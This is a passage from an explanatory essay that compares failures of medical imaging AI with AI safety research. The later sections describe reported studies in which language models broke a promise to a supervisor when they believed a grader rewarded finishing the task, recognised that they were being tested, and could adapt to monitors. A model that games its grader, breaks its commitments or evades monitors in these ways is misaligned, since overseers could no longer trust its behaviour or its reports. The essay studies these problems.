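*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than those using it, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study matched similar patients but did not randomly assign them, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer. Still, a programme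 that judged its AI only by the adenoma detection rate would miss such a problem, because extra tiny adenomas raise the rate as much as dangerous ones do.

There is less evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these endoscopists detect more adenomas with AI. It identifies how they later perform without AI as the priority for research. Trainees may never acquire a skill that experienced doctors could lose and perhaps recover.

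### When the AI writes the first draft

AI has a larger part in the radiologist's work when it drafts whole reports. She edits text that covers every finding and may describe an organ as normal, rather than checking a few marks.

Most of the evidence so far comes from manufacturers. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, its investigational software for drafting reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc calls the study preliminary. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

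Aidoc presents these differences as reductions of 45% and 31%. In absolute terms, there were about 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. These reductions would still be valuable if the drafts caused them, but that depends on whether the cases with and without drafts were equally difficult. PRAIM shows how much such groups can differ when radiologists choose the cases themselves.

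Hiding the source of each report was sensible, because a reviewer who knew that AI had drafted a report might have judged it more harshly or more kindly. But the reviewers' agreement is a proxy for a correct diagnosis. If the AI and the radiologist had both missed a faint tumour, a reviewer reading a fluent and seemingly complete report might have missed it too.

Having the AI draft reports would also weaken any monitoring that compares its output with the radiologist's report, because the two will agree unless the radiologist changes the draft.

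## How far do these cases carry over to other AI systems?

Whether a lesson from medical imaging applies to other AI systems depends largely on whether the failure came from the hospital or from the training. An X-ray upgrade, for example, can't affect an AI that writes computer code. Shortcuts can appear in other systems too, because they come from the way developers train neural networks, and developers train language models and game-playing programs in similar ways.

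### Same training, different models

Zech's network learned to recognise hospitals because this lowered its training loss, so another network trained on the same images would probably have learned to do it too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less predictable problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. If those models behave differently on other data, the developer can't tell from the held-back data which one they have.

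Suppose a model scores eye photographs with the formula a × lesion + b × blur. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the camera adds the blur around lesions. In the training data, every diseased eye has both features and every healthy eye has neither, so the model is perfect whenever a + b = 1. Training changes a and b by equal amounts because the two features always appear together. A model that starts with a = 0.5 and b = −0.3 ends with 0.9 and 0.1, while one that starts with −0.3 and 0.5 ends with 0.1 and 0.9. Both models score similar photographs correctly. But if a new camera doesn't add the blur, the first model gives a diseased eye a score of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1.

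D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by training ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, changing only the random starting numbers in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The test on the new camera was smaller (287 cases against 3,712), but a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies also related scores to risk in nearly the same way on the four familiar camera types, but in clearly different ways on the new one. The same score could therefore mean a different risk depending on which copy a clinic received.

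Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions provided weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types analysed. The variation seemed systematic only for type IV, a fairly dark skin type (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, there is about an 11% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

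The problem also occurs in language models. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but they differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

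For a hospital, this means a local test applies only to the model it tested. If the manufacturer trains a replacement in the same way on the same data, the replacement could pass the manufacturer's test and still do worse on the hospital's cameras. However, underspecification may be easier to fix than a shortcut like the one in Zech's study. Removing that shortcut lowered the score on the pooled images, but a developer with ten copies that score equally well on the original test can try them all on a new camera and keep the best one without lowering the original score.

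### The right skills and the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

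This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Repeatedly running into obstacles would have been a failure of capability instead. The cause resembles underspecification, since "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level.

Varying the training levels helped. When just 2% of them had the coin in a random place, the program reached it far more reliably. But in a maze game where the program had to find a piece of cheese, varying the cheese's position slightly around the top right corner wasn't enough. The program kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

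Training usually aims for a high average reward, which a program can earn while pursuing the wrong goal. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, a program that always runs to the right loses at most 1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested methods that instead focus on regret, the difference between the reward a program gets and the most it could have got. In simple grid worlds, these methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation, although they didn't always find the best solution. Averages can also hide failures in imaging, as when a good overall AUC for detecting collapsed lungs concealed a worse one for patients without a drain.

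Langosco and colleagues note that skill and goal are hard to separate in models that only label their inputs. If a network misses a collapsed lung that has no drain, it may be unable to detect the collapse, or it may have learned to detect drains. Its score doesn't show which. For a system that plans its actions, the distinction affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better predictions about the world would make such a system more competent, but could also make it better at pursuing a wrong goal. It could then do harm over a long series of actions, while an imaging product can only give a wrong result for somebody else to act on.

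### When a model has learned about its grader

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, often using an automatic grader to score the answers. A model may then learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they intend.

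The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, neither with any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool.

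| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before the extra training, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Good behaviour in a test can therefore depend on what the model has learned about the test.

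Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more, although the rise was unclear in some sets. When the documents set users against the leadership and didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less during training. This suggests the later versions had not just become better at absorbing documents. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short, simple tasks.

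Reward-seeking and Zech's hospital shortcut both arise because the training signal does not separate the goal from a proxy that earns the same score. But a shortcut is tied to a particular feature, so developers can collect examples in which that feature is misleading, as Zech's team did by equalising pneumonia rates across hospitals and Langosco's team did by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work for reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score highly on the new examples, so training will not correct its reward-seeking.

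An imaging model has no representation of its grader and gives the same image the same score in a test and in a clinic, so a test on representative images is informative. Language models, however, can change their answers because they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues asked some models to choose between the grader's preference and the users', one wrote in its reasoning that it should choose the users' because graders would reward that. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, warns more generally that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

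A manufacturer of imaging software knows what the test rewards and can choose its test images and reference standard with the published result in mind, which the software itself can't do.

### Imaging evidence in AI safety writing

AI safety researchers use some of the imaging cases as examples, not always accurately. Zech's network learned to recognise both the hospital and features of the disease, as its results in Indiana showed, but Højmark and colleagues describe it as having learned to recognise the hospital "rather than features of the disease". D'Amour and colleagues say the melanoma software reacts to ink because doctors mark the skin around moles they judge to be cancerous, which is plausible but unproven.

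The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI, cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that AI may erode skills. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review describes the doctors' detection rate as 6% lower after several months with AI. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is 6 percentage points, or 21% of the original rate. Inside Privacy's summary omits that the doctors were not using AI during the examinations in which detection fell.

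So the wording understates the fall, but citing the study as evidence of lost skill overstates how certain the cause is. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Another, Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, connected the result with automation bias, but that can't be the direct explanation because doctors working without AI had no suggestions to follow. The study tested software that only marks growths in the bowel, so it is indirect evidence about general-purpose AI.

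*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, handles the study better. It gives both detection rates and classes the finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design with other possible explanations. The review of general-purpose AI could not have considered the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, which found no such loss, because that study was published later.

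Experiments with radiologists support the review's modest claim about automation bias, that people may rely on AI too much even when it is wrong.

An incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, contains a worse mistake. The database classifies news about AI, and its entry *AI-Induced Automation Bias Reduces Mammogram Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023) lists Dratsch's experiment as an incident in which the use of AI harmed patients' health. But the experiment used no real AI and affected no patient's care. The Inside Precision Medicine coverage behind the entry even refers to a "purported AI". If a real product missed a cancer, the case would probably never reach the database.

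### Is imaging the easier problem?

There is a good case that medical imaging differs from many other uses of AI. An imaging product does one fixed task and produces a score that a hospital can compare with a later diagnosis. It is also used in a regulated profession, whose members are trained to do the same task and are legally responsible for the result. A general-purpose agent might write code, answer email and make purchases in a single day, so no single sensitivity figure could describe its performance. Often no later event shows whether it did well. If it recommends one supplier over another, for example, its user may never learn how the other would have performed.

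Even with these advantages, the Swiss screening programme did not know at first that its software scored Philips images differently. If people can overlook a failure that biopsies could reveal, they will probably overlook more failures in work that has no equivalent of a biopsy.

Imaging AI is harder to check than AI agents in some ways. A missed cancer may take years to surface, while a programmer can run an agent's code and see within seconds whether it works. A screening service has to wait weeks or months for enough cancers to evaluate its system, but researchers can put an agent in the same artificial situation a thousand times. An imaging product may also give only a score and a mark, without the written reasoning that many agents provide.

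However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which a monitor examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### Is imaging too different to teach much?

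A sceptic could reply that "easier" is the wrong word, because the most worrying failures of advanced agents don't occur in imaging. An agent might behave well only when it detects a test, which no imaging product does, and a better scanner or a new threshold wouldn't fix that. Human oversight differs too, because a radiologist can read a mammogram without the AI, while the person supervising an agent may be unable to do its work or may have time to check only a tiny part of it.

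Results don't always carry over, even within medicine. Sánchez reports that AI support improved detection in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy. In one colonoscopy trial, the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

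That trial used written cases and a model that is now old. Still, its result resembles that of Agarwal's experiment with chest X-rays, in which the AI was more accurate than most radiologists but did not improve their performance on average. The difficulty of combining human judgement with an AI's may therefore extend beyond imaging products.

Outside medicine too, an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Some developers use monitors, programs that check an AI agent's actions and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and it catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags is right. By comparison, radiologists lost confidence in stroke software when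 one in three of its flags was right.

Hospitals can estimate the sensitivity of breast screening software from past cancers because tumours don't change in response to the software. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, and a reward-seeking agent could adjust its behaviour to what it has learned about the monitor. The monitor might then catch a much smaller share of the agent's future misbehaviour than its sensitivity on past cases would suggest.
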